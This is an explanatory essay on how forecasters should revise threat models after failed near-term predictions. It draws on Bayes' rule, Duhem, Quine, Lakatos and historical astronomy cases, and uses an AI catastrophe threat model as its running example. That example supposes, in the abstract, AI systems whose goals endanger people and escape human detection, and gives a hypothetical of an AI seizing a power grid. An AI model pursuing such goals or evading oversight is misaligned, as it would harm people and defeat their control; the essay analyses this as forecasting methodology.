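# How forecasters should update threat models after failed near-term predictions

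## What a threat model is and how its predictions can fail

A threat model is an account of how a specified harm could come about, made up of claims that together imply a risk. Security engineers, intelligence analysts and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) all use threat models. Because the harm may be decades away or may never come, forecasters test a model by deriving near-term predictions from it, which state what people will observe by a given date, well before the harm itself. When a prediction fails, the forecaster must decide how much the failure counts against the whole model, one of its assumptions, its dates, or whoever made it.

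AI researchers use the term "threat model" loosely. *Threat Models (AI)*, an entry by Dougherty and Pfau on the research website Alignment Forum, defines it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah asks for both a development model, which explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, his deliberately vague label for a powerful AI system), and a risk model, which explains how AGI then leads to catastrophe. Risk managers describe the story in more detail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm, including the barriers that may hold or fail along the way.

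The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, prefers "risk modelling" to "threat modelling" because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. In the broad sense, a threat model can describe a chain of accidents with no attacker.

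### A running example

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It describes four ways a premise could be false, which it calls survival stories. Scientific barriers might keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If such systems arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that aim to.

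Turned round, the survival stories yield a threat model with three claims:

1. AI systems become extremely powerful (the power claim).
2. Some of these systems have goals that endanger people (the goals claim).
3. People fail to detect and disable those systems (the oversight claim).

All three claims are central, because the threat model no longer implies the threat if any one of them is removed. A scientific barrier or a ban would falsify the power claim, harmless goals would falsify the goals claim, and reliable detection would falsify the oversight claim. In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, Svarc interprets "survival story" similarly, as any proposition incompatible with the two premises taken together. This test is enough to set up the example, though philosophers of science have subtler accounts of what makes a claim central.

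The exact wording of a central claim matters because a slightly weaker claim may not imply the harm. Cappelen and colleagues argue that companies will build AI workers to advance some people's interests against other people's, and that such systems will therefore come into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and fight. He thinks this alone gives no strong reason to expect nation states to destroy humanity, and that one would also want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with the psychology of the people who control them. Cappelen and colleagues reply that over thousands of years nation states do pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. The two sides thus disagree partly about the time frame and partly about how much conflict it takes to do lasting damage. Either way, the claim about AI systems'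 goals has to be that they endanger people, not merely that they differ from people's goals.

A peripheral claim is one that the forecaster can drop or change while the threat model still implies the threat. In the example, the invented peripheral claims are that the first extremely powerful system appears before 2035, that the harm comes through attacks on computer networks, and that a firm called company A builds the system. Cappelen and colleagues make no claims this specific. They use a time frame of a few thousand years and decline to compare destruction by military weapons, by an engineered virus or by gradual economic disempowerment.

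There can be many routes to the harm. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. They present all five as avoidable, and point out that survival requires preventing every one. Evidence that rules out one route therefore lowers the total risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the forecaster had specified a narrower harm, such as the collapse of the world's computer networks, the claim about the route would have been central.

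A forecaster's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. To estimate the chance of survival, Cappelen and colleagues suppose that each earlier safeguard has failed and ask how likely the next one is to hold. The same procedure works for the three central claims. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the power claim 50%, the goals claim 50% if the power claim is true, and the oversight claim 80% if both are true. Her credence in the whole threat model is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. Adding detail makes a threat model easier to test but less likely to be true. If she adds that the harm would involve a system built before 2035, and gives that a 50% chance if the three claims are true, her credence in the more detailed model is 10%.

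### From central claims to a dated prediction

None of the three central claims contains a date, so no observation in 2028 can contradict them outright. To obtain a prediction for 2028 the forecaster needs auxiliary assumptions, extra assumptions that connect the central claims to something observable. In Shah's scheme most of them would belong to the development model. A derivation might run as follows:

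- AI systems become extremely powerful. (This is the power claim.)
- They do so gradually, and manage longer and longer tasks along the way.
- Companies keep increasing computing power at the recent rate, ability keeps rising with it, and at that pace AI systems reach month-long software projects during 2028.
- Company A keeps its lead, and no war, chip shortage or ban interrupts its work.
- Someone sets the system a suitable project and judges the result properly.

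The prediction is that by 31 December 2028, an AI system built by company A will complete, without help, a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month.

If the predicted event does not happen, at least one claim used to derive the prediction is false, but the forecaster cannot tell which by logic alone. The claims about goals and oversight were not used in the derivation, so a missed capability forecast is not direct evidence about what goals powerful systems would have or whether people could stop them.

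The auxiliary assumptions are also much easier to undermine than the power claim. Cappelen and colleagues cite scaling laws, the finding that accuracy improves predictably with investment in computing power, as evidence that AGI is on its way. They also report doubts that larger language models may never learn to plan and that developers may run out of human-written data, but they reply that such objections may bear more on the next few decades than on millennia. A shortage of data could make the 2028 prediction fail but barely affect a claim about the next few thousand years. That is a fair defence of the power claim, but a claim that can survive decades of failed predictions also gains little support from any single success.

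To learn from a failed prediction, a forecaster should write down the auxiliary assumptions before the predicted date. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn that a whole safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions fail, and they criticize current practice for often leaving those assumptions undocumented. Forecasts have the same weakness. But when an assumption fails, the claim from which the prediction was derived may still be true. If a war halts company A in 2027, the forecaster loses her reason for expecting the project in 2028 but keeps whatever reasons she had for the power claim.

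### Outcomes that people call failure

"The prediction failed" can describe at least six different outcomes. In the case of company A they look like this:

- The event never comes. Engineers meet a scientific barrier, and no AI system ever completes such a project.
- The event comes late. Company A's system completes the project in March 2030.
- The event comes in another form. Company B's system does it first, or company A's system manages month-long projects in chemistry but not in software.
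- The forecaster gave the event a low probability and it happened. She had put it at 5%, and company A's system finished the project in November 2028.
- People avert the event. A regulator reads the forecast, takes fright and stops the training run.
- The event was conditional on something that did not occur. She had predicted the project only if company A doubled its computing power in 2027, and company A did not.

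On 1 January 2029, a late event looks the same as one that will never happen, and the forecaster has to judge which it is from the length of the wait. If the event was averted, the dated prediction is false but the threat model may still be true, though she needs some evidence that the event would otherwise have happened. If company B arrives first, the peripheral claim about the company was wrong, but the power claim has gained support. A forecaster can excuse almost any failed prediction by saying that the event happened in "another form" if she decides only afterwards what counts as one.

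If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, that doesn't prove the forecast was bad. Someone who makes twenty independent 5% forecasts should expect one of the events to happen, on average.

The conditional forecast is void, neither a success nor a failure, because its condition was not met. More generally, a prediction fails only if its date or condition has arrived and the observations contradict it. Until its date or condition arrives, it is untested, and it stays untested if the date passes and nobody looks. If no one sets company A's system a month-long project in 2028, the forecaster learns almost nothing about what the system could have done. Researchers who study intelligence warnings face a similar sorting problem, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, rejects the simple division of warnings into successes and failures.

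### Bayes' rule, predictions and warnings

How far a failure should lower a credence depends on how surprising it would be if the threat model were true, compared with how surprising it would be if the threat model were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the observation. Then:

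P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds after the observation, where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. The first bracket is the odds before the observation. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the credence, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

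The forecaster has a credence of 20% in the threat model. For 2028, an advocate who fully accepts it might give a 98% chance that company A's system will complete the month-long project and a 2% chance that an AI system will seize control of a national power grid. The forecaster agrees that these would be the right probabilities if the threat model were true. If it were false, she would give the project 50% and the seizure 0.1%.

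| Statement about 2028 | Probability if the threat model is true | Probability if it is false | Her credence if the event does not happen | Her credence if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's system completes the project | 98% | 50% | 1% | 33% |
| An AI system seizes a power grid | 2% | 0.1% | 19.7% | 83% |

If the project does not happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.5, or 1/25. Her odds fall from 1:4 to 1:100, and her credence falls from 20% to about 1%. If the grid stays under human control, the ratio is 0.98/0.999, and her credence hardly moves because that outcome was likely even if the threat model was right.

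The size of the update depends on more than the advocate's confidence. If the forecaster had also given the project a 98% chance assuming the threat model was false, the ratio would have been 1, and her credence in the threat model would have stayed at 20%. Everyone would have made the same mistake, and it would have been about something other than the threat. Her credence fell as far as 1% partly because she was nearly certain of the auxiliary assumptions. If she had trusted them less, she would have given the project less than a 98% chance assuming the threat model was true, and her credence would have fallen less when the project failed to appear.

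The advocate's statement about the project is an ordinary prediction, because he expects the event to happen. His statement about the power grid is a warning. He expects that the grid won't be seized, but mentions the possibility because the damage would be large enough to justify preparing for it. Critics who list the seizure among his failed predictions have misread him.

Probability estimates alone cannot settle how many false alarms are worth tolerating. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) distinguishes forecasters, who estimate how likely an event is, from decision makers, who choose how high that probability must be to sound the alarm. The paper illustrates the tradeoff with hypothetical curves fitted roughly to results from forecasting tournaments. With highly skilled forecasters, an alarm that catches half of the real events also goes off in 16% of the cases where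 no event occurs, and one that catches 99% goes off in 90% of those cases. With ordinary forecasters, the two false-alarm rates are 31% and 96%. A long run of false alarms may therefore reflect a deliberately low threshold rather than poor estimates. The tournaments used questions with between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes answer, and the paper acknowledges that, as of 2022, nobody had tested whether the same ways of selecting and training forecasters would help with much rarer events.

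Warnings are still open to criticism. When Nassim Taleb and others dismissed tournament forecasting as a guide to extreme risks, Tetlock and his colleagues replied that anyone who sets priorities among such risks is already making tacit probability judgments. Without some way to weed out implausible warnings, any group with a vivid worst-case story could veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. If a warning includes a probability, others can dispute it and compare it with the probabilities in rival warnings. Tetlock and his colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%. At 10%, a year without a pandemic was still nine times as likely as a year with one, so the absence of a pandemic would not by itself have made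 the briefings wrong or the preparations foolish.

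## Central and peripheral claims in the philosophy of science

Physicists have long known that a failed prediction shows something is wrong without showing what. Forecasters have the same problem. For more than a century, philosophers of science have argued over which claims are at fault when a test fails, and many of their answers rely on the idea that some claims in a theory are more central than others. This idea is useful for threat models, but "central" has several meanings, and only some of them give forecasters a reason to keep a claim after a failed prediction.

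### Falsification and Duhem's objection

Popper (1957), in *Science*, wrote that his philosophical work began in 1919 with the question of when a theory should count as scientific. His answer relied on an asymmetry between proving and refuting general claims. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes the claim. He concluded that scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, summarized Popper's standard as requiring an honest thinker to specify precisely the conditions under which she would give up her position.

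A forecaster might try to meet that standard by promising to abandon her threat model if company A's system does not complete the month-long project by the end of 2028. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, explained in 1904–5 why such a promise would be unwise. A physicist who predicts a planet's position uses the law of gravity, but also the masses and positions of other bodies and a theory of how his telescope bends light. If the planet appears somewhere else, at least one of these is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

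Popper accepted that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory. He proposed that scientists agree to treat some of their knowledge as unproblematic while they test the rest. Lakatos, a philosopher who tried to repair Popper's account, replied that this agreement already determines which claim a failed prediction will count against. He imagined radio astronomers testing a theory of gravity on a distant star system and finding objects where the theory did not predict them. The astronomers relied on a theory of radio-optics to locate the objects, so the observation refutes the theory of gravity if they trust the radio-optics, and refutes the radio-optics if they trust the theory of gravity instead.

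AI forecasters can have the same dispute. If judges reject the software that company A's system wrote, a sceptic will conclude that the system cannot do the work, while the company may conclude that the judges chose a poor test. The rejection alone doesn't show who is right, though a second panel of judges might.

According to Ivanova, Duhem thought that no rule could determine whether a scientist should make a conservative or a radical change after a failed test, and that scientists ultimately rely on intuition. He limited the problem to physics. He opens *Physical Theory and Experiment* by denying that testing a theory is as logically simple in physics as it is in physiology. Threat models resemble physics in this respect, because a forecaster needs many auxiliary assumptions before she can predict anything.

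### Quine's centre and edge

W. V. Quine extended the difficulty to all belief, which is why Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, treats Quine's thesis as separate from Duhem's. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked the belief that each meaningful statement can be translated individually into terms that refer to immediate experience. He thought we test statements against experience together. He compared human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. A surprising observation at the edge forces some adjustment further in, but people have wide latitude in choosing what to adjust, and could even revise logic or mathematics, which lie deep in the interior. Usually they change something near the edge, because a change near the centre would disturb many other beliefs.

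If Quine is right, logic permits an advocate to keep any claim in a threat model by changing enough of his other beliefs, and it permits a critic to keep rejecting the claim in the same way. Some of those changes would be absurd, but Quine's image does not show how to recognize them.

Some philosophers go further and hold that evidence against a group of claims can never count more heavily against one member than another. On this view, called holism, scientists who keep a favourite hypothesis do so because the result is simpler or requires fewer changes to their other beliefs, and the evidence gives them no reason to keep it. *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (Sober 2004) offers a counterexample in which a patient called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis and nobody knows which of two test kits the clinic used.

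| | Chance of a positive result with tuberculosis | Chance of a positive result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Madison kit | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Middleton kit | 99.0% | 0.5% |

With the Madison kit, a positive result is about 500 times as probable if Newman has tuberculosis as if he does not. With the Middleton kit, it is 198 times as probable. The result is therefore strong evidence for the hypothesis that he has tuberculosis, whichever kit the clinic used, but poor evidence for the auxiliary assumption about which kit that was. If Newman is ill, the result favours Madison by only 997 to 990, and if he is healthy, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. Someone who has no idea whether he is ill learns almost nothing about the kit.

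One counterexample refutes a claim that something can never happen. But Sober's case works because each manufacturer had tried its kit on 2,000 people whose condition it already knew. Forecasters can't calibrate a threat model this way, because there are no past arrivals of extremely powerful AI to test it on. A forecaster can still look for observations that bear on one claim at a time. For example, she can find out whether company A received its chips in 2027 without taking a view on whether AI systems will ever become extremely powerful.

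### Lakatos's hard core and protective belt

Lakatos thought that philosophers should judge series of theories rather than single theories, because scientists rarely test one theory and discard it. They work through a series of theories that share some claims and differ in others, which he called a research programme. The shared claims are the programme's hard core, and the auxiliary hypotheses around them form its protective belt. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt contained claims about the planets' positions and masses and about how astronomers' instruments worked.

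Each programme has a rule, the negative heuristic, that forbids scientists to aim refutations at the hard core. When a prediction fails they must change something in the belt. Lakatos illustrated the rule with an imaginary planet that strays from the path a Newtonian physicist has calculated:

- The physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling it off course. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and find nothing.
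- He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unknown planet. A satellite goes up and detects no cloud.
- He suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Another satellite finds no field.

The physicist never gives up Newton's theory, although physicists would have celebrated any successful search as a triumph for it. Lakatos told the story with more than one ending. In the 1968 paper, a later repair may turn out to be right, and he calls the whole episode an outstanding success. In the longer essay, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, either the physicist invents yet another hypothesis or everyone forgets the matter. The story can end either way, which is a good reason not to judge a rescue by its form alone.

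The rule does have a limit. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had suggested that after a long run of success scientists may simply decide not to let anything refute a theory. Lakatos objected that such a decision would imprison them in it. He thought that scientists might have to abandon a hard core once the programme stopped predicting new facts. (How to judge that is a matter for the later section on which revisions are justified.)

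The negative heuristic is a rule about what researchers should work on next, not what they should believe. Popper, who disliked dogmatism, conceded that scientists who gave up a theory at the first difficulty would never discover how much it could explain. A research group may therefore have good reason to take the goals claim for granted and spend ten years working out its consequences. That reason does not apply to a government deciding whether to restrict AI development, because the government needs to know how likely the claim is to be true.

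### Neptune and Vulcan

In two episodes in the history of astronomy, the same way of defending a theory succeeded once and failed once. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that its orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet could explain the irregularities, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune with a telescope. The mistake was in an auxiliary assumption, that astronomers already knew of every planet large enough to noticeably affect Uranus's orbit.

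Mercury's orbit also conflicted with Newton's theory, because its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, shifted more from one orbit to the next than the theory predicted. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed (Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*). Vulcan did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the extra shift precisely without another planet, which showed that the fault this time lay in the hard core.

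Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times. If anything, he had better grounds for proposing Vulcan, because the method had already led to the discovery of Neptune. Neither always protecting the core theory nor always blaming it would have given the right answer in both cases, since Newtonian gravity held for Uranus and failed for Mercury.

In both cases, it helped that the rescue made a separate claim that astronomers could check with a telescope. But the failure to confirm Vulcan did not quickly overturn Newton's theory. By Lakatos's count, astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly eighty-five years before they accepted it as a refutation. He adds that it took Einstein's theory to make physicists reject Newton's.

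### Three meanings of "central"

Astronomers were right to look for a new planet before they gave up Newton's theory, and one might explain this by saying that the law of gravitation was central. That explanation runs together three different properties:

- **The conclusion needs the claim.** Without the law of gravitation, Newton's theory gives no orbit for Uranus at all. This is the sense in which the power, goals and oversight claims are central to the running example.
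- **Past evidence supports the claim well.** By 1845 the law had a century and a half of successes behind it. One was the return of Halley's comet, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts, Edmond Halley had predicted with its help.
- **Researchers have decided to shield the claim.** Newtonians looked elsewhere for the error because they had adopted the law as part of their hard core.

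Newtonian gravity in 1845 was central in all three ways, which makes it a misleading model for claims that are central in only one. But Lakatos describes the theory as "submerged in an ocean of 'anomalies'" when Newton first produced it, and Newton's followers shielded it anyway while they dealt with the anomalies one by one. They therefore decided to shield it before they had much of the evidence that later justified their confidence.

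William Prout's case shows that a decision to shield a claim can come long before the evidence that supports it. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. He knew of many measurements that contradicted him, and blamed impure samples. After decades of purification, chlorine's measured weight was still about 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. According to Lakatos, the mistake was to assume that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements, which seemed so natural that nobody had stated it. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school recognized that some can be separated only by physical means. The chlorine that chemists had weighed was a mixture of such elements, which is why its atomic weight was not a whole number.

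On Lakatos's account, Prout's supporters were right to persist, but their case is weak evidence that such persistence generally succeeds. Historians remember Prout partly because his idea was eventually vindicated. A fair estimate of how often persistence succeeds would also have to count the forgotten programmes whose supporters persisted for just as long and were wrong.

A claim can also have strong support without being necessary to the conclusion. Suppose records show that company A was the leading developer in each of the past five years. The forecaster may be very confident that it leads today, but the danger would be the same if another company overtook it.

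### Why a necessary claim may have little protection

Suppose 2028 ends without the month-long project. An advocate says that the power claim is central to the threat model, so the failure must lie in an auxiliary assumption, perhaps that there would be enough chips. The power claim is central in the sense that the conclusion depends on it. But only evidence for the claim would make it less likely to be at fault, and the advocate has offered none. If a claim could be protected from refutation because the conclusion depends on it, anyone could protect a dubious claim by making more of the argument depend on it.

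Each claim that a threat model's conclusion needs tends to make the model more fragile. If the conclusion needs three claims, doubt about any one of them casts doubt on the conclusion. Astronomers could reasonably respond to a failed prediction by searching for an unseen planet because the law of gravitation had earned their trust through its earlier successes. A forecaster whose claim about goals has no comparable successes can't justify the same confidence by the similar structure of her argument.

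This does not mean that the central claim should take the blame instead. Gershman points out that probability theory makes no distinction of principle between central and auxiliary hypotheses, and that what separates them is the balance of evidence for each. An auxiliary assumption such as "no war, chip shortage or ban interrupts company A's work" may be so precarious that it remains the likeliest culprit, even beside a central claim of only moderate credibility. The advocate could then be right about the chips. His reason would be the weakness of the assumption, and he should be able to produce some evidence of a shortage. (The next section shows how to divide the blame numerically.)

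### The reply from theory

An advocate could answer that claims can have support other than successful predictions. Nobody had knowingly observed Neptune when Le Verrier and Adams inferred it, and they were right to take the inference seriously. Similarly, the central claims of a threat model might follow from well-established theory even though nobody has yet seen the harm. If so, a missed forecast about one company's software should not weaken those claims much.

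The reply is correct but incomplete. It is unreasonable to demand direct observation of a catastrophe before believing it possible, but how much protection the theory gives depends on its own record. Le Verrier could rely on Newton's laws because they had already predicted other things correctly. In the running example, the power claim has some relevant evidence behind it, because the scaling laws that Cappelen and colleagues cite describe measured improvements. Their case for the goals claim rests on companies' familiar incentives. But the disputed step, as Svarc's objection about nation states showed, is from conflicting interests to the destruction of humanity, and a general theory of commercial incentives has no record of predicting that.

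The support must also be independent of the failed prediction. The forecaster might have used the same extrapolation of computing power to argue for the power claim and to choose 2028. If progress stalls even though company A spends as much as it planned, the failure damages both the date and her argument for the claim, so she could not cite the extrapolation as separate evidence that the claim is safe. An argument that does not use the extrapolation, such as that human brains show that high intelligence is physically possible, would survive, though it would be very weak evidence about when AI systems will reach that level.

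Newton's law of gravity had worked elsewhere in the solar system, but it failed detectably for Mercury, the planet closest to the sun, where the sun's gravity is strongest. A well-supported theory can break down under more extreme conditions. Extremely powerful AI systems would be outside the range that researchers have studied so far, so advocates should be less sure that arguments drawn from weaker systems will still hold. The same applies to critics who are reassured by the good behaviour of weaker systems.

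The reply therefore works for some claims in a threat model but not others, so the forecaster has to examine the support for each one separately. In the running example, the power claim is better supported than the goals claim and so warrants more protection from revision, although the conclusion depends on both.

### The deletion test

Before asking how well the evidence supports a claim, a forecaster needs to know what depends on it. A simple way to find out is to suppose the claim is false, keep the other claims fixed, and ask whether the threat would still exist, whether the harm would be as probable and as severe, and whether the recommended action would still be justified.

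The table applies the test to the running example, using the earlier figure of 20% for the whole threat model. For illustration, 15 of those 20 percentage points are assumed to come from attacks on computer networks and 5 from other routes.

| Claim supposed false | The threat | Its size | The recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems become extremely powerful | Disappears | Zero | Most precautions lose their purpose, but a ban that is holding the systems back must stay |
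| Some of them have goals that endanger people | Disappears | Zero | Developers must keep up whatever work makes the goals harmless |
| People fail to detect and disable those systems | Disappears | Zero | Detection must continue |
| The first such system appears before 2035 | Survives | Zero before 2035, perhaps little changed over the long run | Emergency measures lose much of their justification |
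| The harm comes through computer networks | Survives | 5%, if the systems find no substitute route | Network defence no longer helps against this threat |
| Company A builds the system | Survives | Little changed | Inspecting company A alone is useless, but rules for all developers still make sense |

The claim about computer networks is peripheral, but three-quarters of the estimated risk depends on it. A forecaster who dismissed it as a detail would underestimate how much safer people would be if engineers closed that route.

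The reverse holds for the oversight claim. If it is false, people reliably catch dangerous systems and the threat disappears, but the recommendation to fund detection still stands because detection removed the threat. If a government cancelled that work because nothing had gone wrong, the claim would become true again.

Two mistakes can spoil the test. The first is treating separate claims as one. If the forecaster writes "AI systems become extremely powerful before 2035" as a single claim, deleting it removes the threat, so the date looks essential. Once she splits the claim, she can see that the danger depends on the systems' power and that the date affects only when it arises. The second mistake is deleting claims only one at a time. Removing any one of the five categories in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy leaves four, so each looks dispensable, but removing all five leaves no threat.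 When any one of several claims would be enough to support the threat, the forecaster should also delete them as a group.

The date when the first extremely powerful AI system will appear is peripheral to the threat model's account of the danger, but it deserves care because it can be central to choosing a response. Suppose that in 2028 a government is choosing between immediately halting the largest AI training runs, which would be expensive, and a ten-year programme to develop reliable ways of detecting and disabling dangerous systems. The programme would finish in 2038. If the first extremely powerful system will appear before 2035, that is too late, and the case for the halt is strong. If no such system will appear before 2045, the programme can finish in time and the government may be able to avoid the cost of halting.

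Suppose that the 2028 prediction fails and the forecaster moves her expected arrival date from before 2035 to after 2045. She can truthfully say that her account of the danger has not changed. But if the government ordered the halt because of the earlier date, she must give it a new argument for the halt, perhaps that even a small remaining chance of an early arrival justifies the expense. If she has no such argument, she should advise the government to reconsider the halt.

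## Dividing the blame for a failed prediction with Bayes' rule

A forecaster usually trusts some of the claims behind a failed prediction more than others. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish the purely logical form of Duhem's problem from an epistemic form, in which extra information can justify suspecting a particular assumption. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to express that information in numbers.

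### Four possibilities

Write h for the central claim, a for the auxiliary assumption and e for the observation that contradicts the prediction. Beforehand there are four possibilities: h and a are both true, only h is true, only a is true, or neither is. If h and a together rule out e, then observing e eliminates the possibility that both are true. The forecaster weights each of the others by how probable it made the observation:

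new P(h) = P(h and not-a) × P(e | h and not-a) / P(e)

Here P(e) is the total probability of the observation. She finds it by adding the same kind of product for all the surviving possibilities. To find the new P(a), she swaps h and a in the formula.

According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, Prout thought that the atoms of heavier elements are clumps of hydrogen atoms, so chlorine's weight seemed to require a fraction of a hydrogen atom. Let h be Prout's hypothesis and a the assumption that chemists were weighing pure chlorine accurately. Suppose that a chemist is 90% confident in h and 60% confident in a, and treats them as independent. He thinks a weight like chlorine's had a 2% chance if h is true and a is false, and a 1% chance if h is false. These are stock figures for illustration, and no chemist of the time wrote down such credences.

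| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of the observed weight | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both h and a are true | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only h is true | 36% | 2% | 0.72% | 87.8% |
| Only a is true | 6% | 1% | 0.06% | 7.3% |
| Neither is true | 4% | 1% | 0.04% | 4.9% |

His credence in Prout's hypothesis falls only from 90% to 87.8%, while his credence in the measurements falls from 60% to 7.3%, so he can go on believing the hypothesis without being dogmatic.

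A chemist with more confidence in the measurements would reach the opposite conclusion, as Stas did. If she began with the same 90% credence in h but gave the measurements 99%, the same observation would leave her with 15% credence in h and 84% in the measurements. Both chemists have applied Bayes' rule correctly. The one who distrusted the samples was luckier, since chlorine did turn out to be a mixture, but he reasoned no better from the evidence he had.

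### How well the rival theories do

The standard Bayesian treatment comes from the philosopher Jon Dorling, who developed it using a case from astronomy. Astronomers had found that the Moon's motion was slowly speeding up, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this. Scientists hailed the result as a triumph. Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so the same data counted against the theory, but scientists treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

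Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this lopsided reaction was rational. He assigns a prior probability of 90% to Newton's theory and 60% to the assumption about friction. He also estimates that a scientist of the time would have given only 2% of their credence in rival theories to those that could produce such an effect without friction. After updating on the failed prediction, the probability of Newton's theory is 89.7% and that of the assumption is 0.3%.

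The assumption still takes most of the blame when Dorling swaps the starting figures of 90% for Newton's theory and 60% for the assumption. The theory then falls from 60% to 56%, and the assumption from 90% to about 7%, so the theory's head start doesn't explain its survival. Dorling concludes that the least probable claim doesn't always lose the most probability. Newton's theory survived because nearly all the serious alternatives had as much trouble accounting for the Moon.

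If the rivals had predicted the speeding-up, Newton's theory would have needed its high starting probability to remain credible. Suppose a scientist gives Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the assumption about friction 99%. With Dorling's estimate for the rivals, the theory's probability falls to 75%. If every rival had predicted the observation, it would have fallen to about 8%.

Dorling thinks social science theories are usually in this weaker position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. His defenders could say that workers had gained more power than he expected. But the failure still badly damaged his theory, because plenty of other theories predicted the rise without that added assumption.

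Most threat models are closer to Marx's position than to Newton's. If AI systems will never become extremely powerful, it is no surprise that company A's system failed to complete a month-long project by the end of 2028. The advocate therefore cannot use the Moon example to argue that this failure should barely lower confidence in his claim that AI will become extremely powerful. His argument would be stronger if the sceptics had also expected the project to succeed.

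A prediction can fail and still raise the credence in the theory behind it. Physicists designed the Einstein–de Haas experiment to test the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two, which relativistic quantum mechanics later explained. Dorling argues that the result strongly supported the theory anyway, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect an effect like it. He adds that someone who correctly predicts an unlikely revolution and gets only the date wrong is in a similar position.

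A forecaster should therefore update on everything she has observed. If the project has not arrived by the end of 2028, that is evidence against the power claim. Its arrival in March 2030, when most sceptics thought it would never arrive, may be evidence for the claim, but she can update on that only once it happens.

### Strevens's objection

In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, Strevens (2001) argues that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution. In the calculation for Prout, the chemist judged the observed weight to be twice as probable if h alone was true as if h was false. That judgement already favours h by two to one, and someone who doubts that evidence can single out one claim in a group will want to know where the judgement came from.

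An observation can affect h in two ways. It can show that h and a are not both true, which is the effect that matters for Duhem's problem, and it can also bear on h by some other route. Strevens's example involves a scientist called Newstein. In a simple version, people believe h partly because Newstein, whom they respect, vouches for it. If the observation also makes Newstein look unreliable, h loses support for a reason that has nothing to do with a. This is the Newstein effect. Gershman suggests that observations which bear on h by another route are probably rare. They may be commoner in forecasting, because outsiders who cannot check a threat model often rely on the reputation of whoever proposed it. (The later section on forecasters' records takes this up.)

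To isolate the effect of refuting the combination, Strevens supposes that the observation bears on h in no other way. The result is a simpler formula:

new P(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

The numerator is the probability that h is true and a is false, and the denominator is the probability that h and a are not both true. P(a|h) is the forecaster's credence in the auxiliary assumption if the central claim is true, and it equals P(a) if the two are independent. The formula is easier to remember in odds, because the forecaster multiplies her old odds on h by the chance, given h, that the auxiliary assumption was false. Dorling reaches the same rule for experiments in which the rival theories predict the result.

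The next table gives three cases in which h and a are independent.

| Case | h before | a before | h after | a after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-supported claim, shaky assumption | 90% | 60% | 78% | 13% |
| Speculative claim, shaky assumption | 30% | 60% | 15% | 51% |
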